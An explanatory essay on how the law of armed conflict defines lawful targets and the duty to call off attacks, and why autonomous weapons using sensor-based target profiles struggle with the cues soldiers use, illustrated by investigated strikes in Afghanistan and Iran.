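# Recognising lawful targets and halting attacks: why autonomous weapons struggle with the cues humans use

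## When may a person or object be attacked, and when must an attack stop?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have used one kind, automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, since about 1980. Like any other weapon, an autonomous weapon is subject to the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and custom that govern how the parties to a war may fight. Under that law, an attacker may strike a person or object only while certain facts are true, for instance that the person belongs to the enemy's armed forces and has not surrendered. If those facts turn out to be false, or stop being true, the attack must stop.

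Soldiers use cues such as a uniform, a rifle, the way someone moves or raised hands to judge whether a target is lawful or protected. A cue is anything observable that a human or machine treats as evidence of that status. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns how to turn these cues into something a sensor can detect, which is often harder for cues that should halt an attack than for those that start one.

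Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies mainly to wars between states. It has 175 parties, compared with 196 for the Conventions. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and India and Israel never signed. Those states must still follow customary law, which consists of rules that bind states because states generally observe them as legal obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law, keeps a numbered catalogue of customary rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper, cites a number from it for nearly every rule described below: Rules 1 and 7 for distinction, Rule 6 for civilians who join the fighting, Rule 8 for military objectives,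 Rule 47 for soldiers out of the fight, Rule 14 for proportionality, Rule 16 for verifying a target and Rule 19 for calling off an attack. The catalogue is the ICRC's interpretation of what states do and accept. A state outside the Protocol can agree with the substance of a rule and still object to the treaty's wording.

### Combatants, civilians and civilians who fight

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains. An enemy may attack them because of their status, whatever they are doing, so a soldier asleep in barracks is as lawful a target as one firing a machine gun. People outside the armed forces are civilians, except inhabitants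 who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, though states and lawyers disagree about how much doubt is required.

Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing one. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during the engagement, and beforehand while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Dress and visible weapons are therefore useful cues, but they can mislead in both directions. A fighter who breaks the rule by wearing jeans does not become a civilian. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which the ICRC adopted as its institutional position, points out that this would reward irregular forces with civilian protection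 for failing to distinguish themselves. Carrying a gun does not prove that someone is a combatant either, since Article 65 lets civil defence workers, such as rescuers and firefighters, carry light individual weapons for self-defence or to keep order.

Civilians can lose their protection. Under Article 51 they keep it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that neither the Conventions nor the Protocols define. Melzer fills the gap with three criteria, and an act has to meet all of them to count as direct participation:

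1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that have protection from direct attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act leads directly to that harm, or forms an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

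The belligerent nexus is the least visible of the criteria. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. A thief who wants to sell them for personal gain is not directly participating in hostilities and stays protected. If the thief means to supply the other side, an opponent may attack for as long as the participation lasts, even though the theft may look the same.

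According to Melzer, a civilian who takes part in a specific hostile act loses protection while preparing for it, travelling to it, carrying it out and travelling back, and regains protection afterwards. A stricter rule applies to members of armed groups that fight for a non-state party. A member whose continuous function is to take part in the fighting (a "continuous combat function") has no civilian protection for as long as that function lasts. Two men hoeing neighbouring fields can therefore differ in status, if one is a villager who joined a single ambush last night and the other is a standing member of the group between operations. A mistake about either man's status also distorts the attacker's assessment of expected civilian harm, which does not have to count civilians who are directly participating.

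This guidance is not binding, because only courts, or states acting collectively, can give the law a binding interpretation. Some 40 to 50 legal experts came to each of five meetings between 2003 and 2008, and Melzer acknowledges that the text does not necessarily reflect a unanimous or even a majority view among them. Lawyers, including some who reject the guidance's account of when protection returns, still tend to start from the three criteria.

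### Out of the fight

Combatants can also become immune from attack. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because they are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are so incapacitated by unconsciousness, wounds or sickness that they cannot defend themselves. A prisoner who tries to escape loses this protection, as does a wounded soldier who reaches for a grenade.

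The article protects anyone the attacker recognises as hors de combat and anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. A soldier who shoots a surrendering enemy after failing to look properly therefore cannot plead ignorance. The qualifier "in the circumstances" excuses a gunner who fires at a distant trench at night and does not see a white cloth that nobody in that position could have seen. The drafters in 1977 had a human observer in mind, and it is unclear how the standard applies to a weapon that has no way to represent surrender. The ICRC thinks that using such weapons against people might, depending on the circumstances, breach the separate ban in Article 40 on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

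Under Article 42, an attacker may not shoot at someone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, and must give that person a chance to surrender on landing in enemy-held territory, unless a hostile act is apparent. Airborne troops get no such protection. The two can be hard to tell apart by sight, because both descend by parachute and differ in why they jumped.

### When an object becomes a military objective

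Under Article 52, an object may be attacked only if it passes two tests. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Nature, location, purpose and use differ a good deal in what they require an attacker to know. Most of the examples here come from the ICRC.

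| Ground | Example | Fact the attacker has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, a warship, a military radar | What the object is |
| Location | A hill | Whether the ground matters to the fighting |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends to do |
| Use | A hotel housing troops | Whether the troops are still there |

Only the first row describes something fairly stable. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective while it does so, and a civilian object again afterwards. Even a tank has to satisfy the advantage test at the time of the attack, but its contribution to the enemy's war effort varies much less. Article 52 also requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship or other things normally dedicated to civilian purposes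 for military action.

Article 56 also gives dams, dykes and nuclear power stations special protection. Even when they are military objectives, they may not be attacked if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses, with narrow exceptions. States may mark these sites with three bright orange circles to help attackers recognise them. The protection applies even without the marking, so a sensor's failure to detect orange circles is weak evidence that a site is unprotected.

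### The duty to verify and the duty to call off

Article 57 turns these definitions into duties for the attacker, and two of them organise the rest of the subject.

Before an attack, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects, that they have no special protection, and that they are military objectives the Protocol allows them to attack. Lawyers call this target verification.

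Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that is under way or awaiting execution once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Below, to abort an attack means to cancel or suspend it after it has been ordered or begun. A soldier's surrender during an assault is another reason to stop, because Article 41 forbids making that person the object of attack.

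The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. The clause on cancelling does not say who must act or to whom the reason for cancelling must become apparent, and it lacks the words "everything feasible". On a narrow reading, then, an attacker must respond to information that an attack should stop but need not look for it. The ICRC reads the duty more broadly. It holds that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend, must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and cannot satisfy the duty with instructions issued beforehand. On the narrow reading, a weapon that cannot perceive a surrender would never have to stop for one, which is hard to reconcile with the words "should be recognized" in Article 41.

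*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian death, injury and damage expected as a side effect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. In these duties, *feasible* means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones.

Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an attacker has to verify the target before weighing the side effects, because the proportionality question only arises for an attack on a military objective.

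Feasibility also depends on equipment. Algeria declared in 1989 that what is feasible under the Protocol depends on the circumstances and on the information and means available at the time (declaration reproduced by WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization). A patrol with binoculars and a headquarters with three drones overhead therefore have the same duty, but the headquarters has to do more to meet it.

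### Weapons that find their own targets

Autonomous weapon systems have no single agreed definition. The most common one follows a US Department of Defense directive, which describes a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and say that the ICRC, many states and campaigners against such weapons use it. It is broad enough to cover landmines, missiles that home on radar emissions and missile interceptors, and it does not require artificial intelligence. Some definitions have been much narrower. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could say it had no fully autonomous weapons.

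In 2026 the UN's group of governmental experts, the main diplomatic forum on the subject, agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this wording excludes little, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) had already argued against the qualifier "lethal" because lethality comes from how people use a weapon rather than from its design.

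Under the standard view, a weapon that steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, is not autonomous. Software that recommends targets and leaves the strike to someone else is not autonomous either.

In outline, a person activates an autonomous weapon, and its sensors measure physical quantities such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. The weapon compares these readings with a *target profile*, a stored pattern such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person has chosen a category of target and, usually, an area and a period. Boulanin and colleagues stress that this person will not necessarily know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. Lawyers disagree about whether the person can complete the duties of Article 57 at the moment of activation.

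The clearest example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to defend ships. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at airborne threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. The task suits a machine because there is little time to respond and radar can directly measure an anti-ship missile's speed and its course towards the ship. The missile is also a military objective by nature and carries nobody.

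Most present-day use resembles this case. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies have used them with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

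The restraint may not last. The ICRC points to swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting, and offensive loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Sari also expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to a wider range of targets and places.

### Looking for a target and noticing a reason to stop

Evidence that a target is lawful can be specified in advance. Engineers can record how a class of submarine sounds and moves, and store the result as a profile. The weapon can then ignore anything that does not match. If it finds no match, it does not attack, and the worst result is a missed chance to attack a lawful target.

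It is a different task to notice evidence that a target is not lawful, or no longer is. There is no obvious limit to what might count as evidence. A soldier may collapse, a crew may surrender, a bus may pull alongside, or the troops may leave the hotel. Any of these can happen at any moment up to impact, often after the weapon has registered a match. The match can also remain accurate after the target's legal status changes. The requisitioned truck has the same shape and engine heat after the soldiers have climbed out and a family has climbed in, so a weapon that checks only for the truck will keep confirming its target.

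This division does not match the two duties in Article 57. Verification already includes looking for reasons not to attack, because the attacker has to check for civilian status and special protection before launch. After launch, a person or system still monitoring the attack has to detect any new reason to stop, and for an autonomous weapon that may be only its own sensors.

Two errors are possible at that point. A *false strike* hits a protected person or object, and a *false abort* halts a lawful attack. For Phalanx the balance is unusually simple, because a missile cannot surrender, fall wounded or go back to civilian use, and a false abort may lead to the loss of the ship. With the truck, a false strike kills the family, while a false abort lets some soldiers drive on.

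## Which cues do soldiers rely on, and how often do they misread them?

A soldier watching the requisitioned truck from a hillside has to infer its legal status, because neither a soldier nor a sensor can see that status directly. Soldiers usually infer it from several cues at once, nearly all of which also have an innocent explanation.

| Cue | What soldiers take it as evidence for | Why it can mislead |
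|---|---|---|
| Uniform and insignia | Membership of the armed forces | Irregular fighters often wear none, and military medics wear them but have protection |
| Weapon carried openly | A fighter, or someone about to fight | Guards and herders own rifles, and tools resemble them at a distance |
| Hostile act, such as firing or planting a bomb | An attack under way | Digging in a road can look like laying a mine |
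| Hostile intent, such as driving at a checkpoint | An attack about to start | The driver may not have noticed the warning |
| Position near a base or firing point | A part in what happens there | Civilians live and work beside military sites |
| Movement in convoy, or a sudden change of route | A military manoeuvre | Families travel together, and people flee gunfire |
| Association with known fighters | Membership of their group | Fighters have relatives, landlords and shopkeepers |
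| Behaviour watched over days ("pattern of life") | A person's function, or a building's use | The observers see a slice of time, and little of it indoors |

Several weak cues can look like strong evidence when an observer uses one to interpret the next. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, describe American soldiers in Afghanistan who saw a group of people cutting grass where insurgents had attacked before. The workers were women and girls, but they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, and the soldiers mistook them for men and their metal sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all aged between six and seventeen. The earlier attacks there made the sickles easier to mistake for guns, which in turn made the workers easier to mistake for men.

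Hostile act and hostile intent are terms from the *rules of engagement*, a state's orders to its troops on when they may use force. The US standing rules of 2005 define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against American forces or people they protect, including force used to impede their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, though under the rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Soldiers may fire in self-defence only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. If commanders have declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack anyone they identify as a member of it, whatever that person is doing.

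These definitions do not match the legal test for direct participation in hostilities. A patrol may shoot in self-defence at an armed robber who points a rifle at it, but if the robber's act has no belligerent nexus, the patrol may not track the robber down and attack the next day on the grounds that the robber was participating in hostilities.

Soldiers at checkpoints can easily misread a driver's intent. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study from the American research organisation CNA, reports that US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing on vehicles and people that seemed threatening at checkpoints or near convoys. Many drivers had not seen a soldier waving in the dust. Others saw a green warning laser and took it as a signal to proceed. Failing to stop is evidence of hostile intent only if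 the driver has understood the order to stop, so better warnings make it a more reliable cue. When forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians, overall civilian harm rose.

Longer observation helps but has weaknesses. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, pattern-of-life assessments tend to include places linked to a threat and leave out civilian and humanitarian sites, which biases them towards finding a threat. The attack may also come days or weeks after the assessment. A surveillance team can also correctly identify a fighter's vehicle, lose track of it in traffic and then follow a civilian one instead.

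### Positive identification

Positive identification (PID) is the procedure meant to catch such mistakes. American rules issued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required it before any engagement and defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target".

In a typical air strike, someone on the ground or at a headquarters nominates a target and describes it to the aircrew. The crew finds it with cameras or other sensors and reports what they see, and the two sides compare descriptions, coordinates and landmarks until they agree they are looking at the same thing. Whoever has authority to approve the strike then decides whether the evidence meets the required level of certainty. For a planned strike on a building, analysts do most of this work beforehand, assembling imagery and reports and entering the building in a target database.

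Positive identification (PID) does not by itself satisfy the law. Sari divides the legal duty of target verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing which particular person or object it is. A crew can get the last element right by finding the compound that headquarters described, even if headquarters was wrong about what the compound was. PID is also a judgement made at one moment, while the duty to abort and the need to assess proportionality continue afterwards. A commander may also set a stricter standard of identification than the law requires, so a strike can break the rules of engagement and still be lawful.

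### Strikes on unnamed people

The law does not require an attacker to know a target's name, and soldiers in most wars rarely do. This became contentious when the United States began using drones in Pakistan and Yemen to kill unidentified people because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Officials called these attacks *signature strikes*, as opposed to "personality strikes" on named individuals.

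Whether such a strike is lawful depends on what the signature is evidence of. In the 2013 article *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, Heller examined the signatures that the US government had reportedly used. Some, such as planning attacks or handling explosives, were legally adequate if the evidence for them was good. Others were inadequate, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, or associating with known militants.

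"Military-aged male" is a common label in American surveillance reports. It describes sex and apparent age, which don't show that someone belongs to an armed force or is doing anything hostile. The label is also very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. In a hypothetical district with 10,000 men of fighting age, of whom 200 are fighters, an observer who treated every such man as a fighter would be right 2 per cent of the time. Suppose the observer also used a behavioural signature, such as travelling at night in a group, that 80 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the other men show. It would pick out 160 fighters and 490 civilians, so about three in four of the men it picked out would be civilians, even though the signature is sixteen times as common among fighters.

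The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence showed otherwise after their deaths. The administration said in 2016 that this was not its practice. If it had been, mistaking civilian men for combatants would have been hard to discover, because officials would have used the same assumption to select targets and to classify the dead.

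### Four strikes that went wrong

Official investigations have reconstructed a few failures in enough detail to show which cues people saw and what they made of them.

On 21 February 2010 a Predator drone crew in Nevada spent about four hours following three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. American special forces were operating in a village nearby, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The crew took the convoy of men for an assault force, and when the men stopped at dawn to pray, the crew saw this as typical of the Taliban. When the vehicles turned away from the village, observers thought they were trying to outflank the soldiers. The passengers were civilians travelling together on a dangerous road.

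A good deal of evidence contradicted the crew's reading. The convoy was about twelve kilometres from the soldiers and heading away from them. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported children. The crew disputed this, the children became "adolescents" in later messages, and the attack went ahead against what the crew described as about twenty military-aged men. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and killed up to 23 people, stopping only after their crews noticed women among the survivors. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Two command posts also failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat. As a result, the commander, who could have called off the strike, had a much more one-sided picture than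 the people watching the screens.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz. US Central Command counted 30 dead, and MSF later counted 42. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a government intelligence building about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites loaded, and its data link then failed. The crew moved to a more distant orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From there, the coordinates led their sensors to an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building that fitted the verbal description and found the hospital.

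Central Command's investigation, released in 2016, describes several chances to notice the error. When the aircraft returned to a closer orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the building that matched the description. Nobody was firing from the hospital. About a minute before the attack, the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there recognised them as the hospital's. The investigation noted that no red cross or red crescent was readily visible to the crew at night, though the hospital's protection did not depend on one. MSF staff telephoned the US military about twelve minutes after the firing began. The officers responsible realised the mistake some seventeen minutes later, after the gunship had finished its attack.

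Unlike the crew in Kunduz, who had little time and faulty equipment, those who killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had several drones and about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone operators followed such a car from a building they associated with Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The observers saw him make stops, collect a bag that held a laptop and load containers of water, and thought he was preparing a bombing. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of the family home, killing Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children.

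Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and failures of communication. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, which Said thought was easy to miss in real time but visible to someone looking for it. He therefore recommended giving someone in the strike cell the task of challenging the prevailing interpretation. He also concluded that a lack of high-resolution video played a role, as Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. The military held no one accountable, a decision that PBS NewsHour discussed in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*.

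The worst recent case came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The school shared a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used, and Just Security notes that those buildings were a lawful target. The school building had once been part of the base. No one has described any live observation in this case. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that the target list described the school building as a factory.

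In this case, the database had not been updated to reflect visible changes at the site. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but a reviewer who did not compare old images with new ones had little reason to doubt the target. A letter from 25 US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites press reports that an analyst remarked in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool not connected to the authoritative target database. According to the letter, the system also displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, and staff reportedly ignored them for "expediency".

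Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation, according to which Pentagon reviewers also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Both accounts can be true. The outdated entry was a human failure, but Semafor describes the Pentagon's main targeting software as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes, and someone might have used that time to compare the photographs. Both accounts depend on unnamed officials and a review that the Pentagon had not released. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026).

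### How large a share of civilian harm comes from misidentification

The most widely used figures come from Larry Lewis and colleagues at CNA, who have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, including some in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They distinguish two main causes of accidental harm. In *misidentification*, the attacker strikes civilians, believing they are the enemy. In *collateral damage*, the attacker strikes a real military target and harms civilians nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski report that about half the incidents in Afghanistan were misidentifications, although American commanders there had assumed that nearly all civilian casualties were collateral damage.

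Between 2006 and 2008, international forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties and failed, which Lewis and Ilachinski attribute to the mistaken assumption. A more accurate bomb does not protect a family that the pilot has mistaken for insurgents. After 2009, when forces began to act on analysis of actual incidents, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year.

Misidentification also takes two forms. In a *misperception*, as with the grass-cutters, the observer draws the wrong conclusion from how someone looks or behaves. In a *misassociation*, as in Kunduz, someone attaches correct information about a real enemy to the wrong person or place, a mistake that a weapon with perfect sensors could still make.

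Much of what CNA classes as collateral damage involves attackers missing a reason to stop. In most of the cases its analysts reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm civilians. One leading cause in recent American operations was people or vehicles moving into the target area unnoticed. Drone operators often zoom in during the last moments before firing, which sharpens their view of the target but removes the surroundings from the screen. By the time they saw the person or vehicle, it was too late to abort or steer the weapon away. Some crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before the decision to fire. In other cases, aircraft called in to defend troops under fire kept attacking after the danger had passed.

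People who quote the figure of one half often leave out its limits. It is a share of incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it does not give the probability that a soldier who fires has misidentified the target. Calculating that probability would also require the number of engagements in which soldiers identified the target correctly. The figure counts incidents rather than deaths, and it is an estimate for Afghanistan, where the enemy wore no uniform. The share could be very different in a war between regular armies.

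The records are incomplete too. Lewis and Ilachinski call the military's tracking "by no means perfect", though CNA supplemented it with press and civil society reports where it could. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study of American strikes, lists over-reliance on inadequate video among the problems with investigations of civilian casualties. An investigator who has only the footage that misled the crew may repeat the crew's mistake, and the incident will then be counted as a successful strike on militants.

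No comparable figures exist for false aborts, because there is usually no investigation when a crew decides not to fire on men who were in fact fighters. The record of human error therefore consists almost entirely of mistaken attacks.

### Do machines only have to beat this record?

If people misread cues this often, an autonomous weapon might not need to be very good to do better. Trabucco and Heller make this argument with some care. They object that critics of autonomous weapons focus on the limits of machines and assume that soldiers can comply with the law. They want researchers to compare how soldiers and machines perform the specific tasks that the law requires in each situation.

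Trabucco and Heller argue that noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear all degrade a soldier's judgement. Soldiers also tend to identify an unknown vehicle as the enemy's because they expect to see the enemy. In experiments by Witt and Brockmole (2012), people holding a gun were more likely to perceive an object in someone else's hand as a gun. Soldiers misidentify even their own side. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties and 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed. A machine does not tire or fear for its life, so it can risk being destroyed while it waits and gathers more information. Trabucco and Heller add that machines will improve, while the limits of human cognition will persist. They argue that if machines become better than soldiers in some situations, the duty to take feasible precautions would oblige states that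 have them to use them there.

They do not say this point has arrived. They accept that machine judgement lags behind human judgement, and that the systems they looked at had difficulty recognising objects in dense cities. One of their more encouraging examples is a security scanner that detects weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but it scans people one at a time as they walk through a doorway. It also detects only whether someone is carrying a weapon, which is not enough to establish that they may lawfully be attacked.

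The four strikes give this argument mixed support. Kunduz supports it, because the coordinates eventually led to the right building and the crew overrode them. But the drone crew that followed the convoy in Uruzgan was in Nevada and in no physical danger, and the people who watched the white Corolla had most of a day to do so. Expectation explains these failures better than fear and exhaustion do, and the people who program or brief a machine can pass their expectations on to it. A weapon programmed to find a white Corolla leaving a particular building would have found Ahmadi's. At Minab, the missiles went to the location recorded in the database.

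In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that AI can magnify old sources of error and add new ones. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which eight US Marines had to get past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system missed them all. The box would hardly have fooled a human sentry. An equally strange error in the other direction would mean striking someone or something that isn't a target, and the person responsible for the weapon would have trouble foreseeing that error by imagining what a tired soldier might get wrong.

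Weapons that run the same software also make the same mistakes. Suppose soldiers mistake 2 in every 100 groups of farm workers for fighters, and the software mistakes 1 in 100. Over 1,000 varied encounters, the soldiers would fire on about 20 groups and the weapons on about 10. But suppose the software always fails when workers carry sickles at shoulder height in low sun. If 1,000 of these weapons encounter that scene on the same harvest morning, all 1,000 will fire, even though their error rate over the year may still be lower than the soldiers'. An enemy who discovers the flaw can also recreate the scene on purpose, for instance to draw fire onto civilians.

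This is a difference of degree, because people share errors too. Everyone looking for a white Corolla in Kabul was working from the same warning. Shared software also has an advantage that could support Trabucco and Heller's argument, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But the engineers have to find the fault first, and copies of one program would all interpret a scene the same way, so none would catch another's mistake. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped because they noticed women they had not expected to see.

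Putting a person in charge of a machine does not reliably combine the strengths of both. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof presents this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion, and says the crew believed the ship's combat system when it labelled the airliner a fighter, despite contrary data. The Navy's own investigation emphasised the crew's errors. It found that the system had worked as designed and had shown the aircraft climbing, but that crew members under stress reported a descent because they were fitting the data to the attack they expected. Both supporters and opponents of autonomy can cite the case, because the error arose in the interaction between the crew and the machine.

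Lewis and Ilachinski propose a more modest use of the same technology. Software could alert operators when a person enters the target area, when they are no longer watching the vehicle they started with, or when they have missed a visible red cross. They examined the Kabul strike and concluded that such tools might have helped to avert it. A mistaken alert would cause a delay or a false abort, and a person would still decide whether to fire.

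For weapons that do decide for themselves, Trabucco and Heller endorse the simpler remedy of letting them attack only categories of target that are lawful "without question". This would avoid most of the mistakes described here, because even those who fired saw almost none of the people they fired on as belonging to such a category. It also requires someone to define the category in terms that a sensor can measure.

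## How is a legal category turned into something a sensor can match?

No sensor can measure whether something is a military objective. Whoever programs an autonomous weapon therefore has to describe the target by features that a sensor can measure. For a self-propelled howitzer, a large gun on an armoured and usually tracked vehicle, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers and commanders start with a legal category, in this case objects that are military objectives by nature.
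2. They choose a type of target within it, the enemy's self-propelled howitzers.
3. Engineers look for features of that type that the weapon's sensors can measure, such as a turret, a long barrel, tracks and a hot engine.
4. They build a target profile from those features, either by writing down values or by training software on example images.
5. After launch, the weapon compares its sensor readings with the profile and calculates a match score.
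6. If the score reaches a threshold that people set in advance, and any other conditions hold (the object is inside the permitted area, for instance), the weapon strikes.

From the third step onwards, the howitzer is represented only as a pattern of measurements. The British non-profit Article 36 writes in *Target profiles* (2019) that a sensor-based weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

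The simplest profiles contain a single number. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kilograms. The first is meant for enemy soldiers, but its profile also covers children, farm animals and vehicles. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms excludes people on foot but still includes buses and tractors. Other weapons already use the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. These profiles fit the intended target much better, though Article 36 stresses that every profile is only an approximation of the intended target. The more objects a weapon encounters, the more likely it is to meet one that fits the profile but is not a target.

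A weapon can hit the wrong thing in two ways. In a *recognition error*, it mistakes one object for another, such as an excavator for a howitzer. In a *proxy error*, it recognises the object correctly, but the object lacks the legal status that the profile stands for. A weapon that finds trucks with perfect accuracy will still strike the requisitioned truck after the soldiers have left it. Better cameras and software reduce recognition errors, but they reduce proxy errors only if they also measure something closer to the legal fact.

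### Stored profiles, learned profiles and thresholds

Engineers create a stored profile by writing down the values that count as a match, and anyone with access to the file can read them. For a learned profile, they give software thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until it separates howitzers from everything else in the set. Nobody writes a list of features, and it may be impossible to extract one afterwards. Article 36 warns that an object that triggers a false match may look nothing like the target to a person.

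Learned profiles can also seem to work when they do not. If most of the howitzers in the training images stood on muddy firing ranges and most of the lorries stood on roads, the software may have partly learned to recognise mud. It will then score well on test images from the same collection but can mistake a lorry in a muddy field for a howitzer.

Both kinds of profile need a threshold for how closely an object must match. The software calculates a match score from the sensor readings, and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score is at or above the threshold. Suppose that, with a threshold of 0.7, a weapon matches 95 of 100 howitzers in a test, along with 40 of 1,000 other vehicles. At 0.9, it might match only 80 of the howitzers but just 5 of the other vehicles. If the two groups' scores overlap, any threshold will miss some howitzers or match some other vehicles. The chance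 that an object is a howitzer also depends on how common howitzers are in the area, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the chance is 90 per cent.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and the person who activates the weapon has to know what falls above it. Article 36 expects a commander to have a working knowledge of everything likely to trigger a strike, including things nobody meant to attack, but not to know the sensor values. If a weapon homes in on hot vehicle engines, for example, engineers should not test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it in the circumstances is an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits even if the weapon happens to hit a lawful target.

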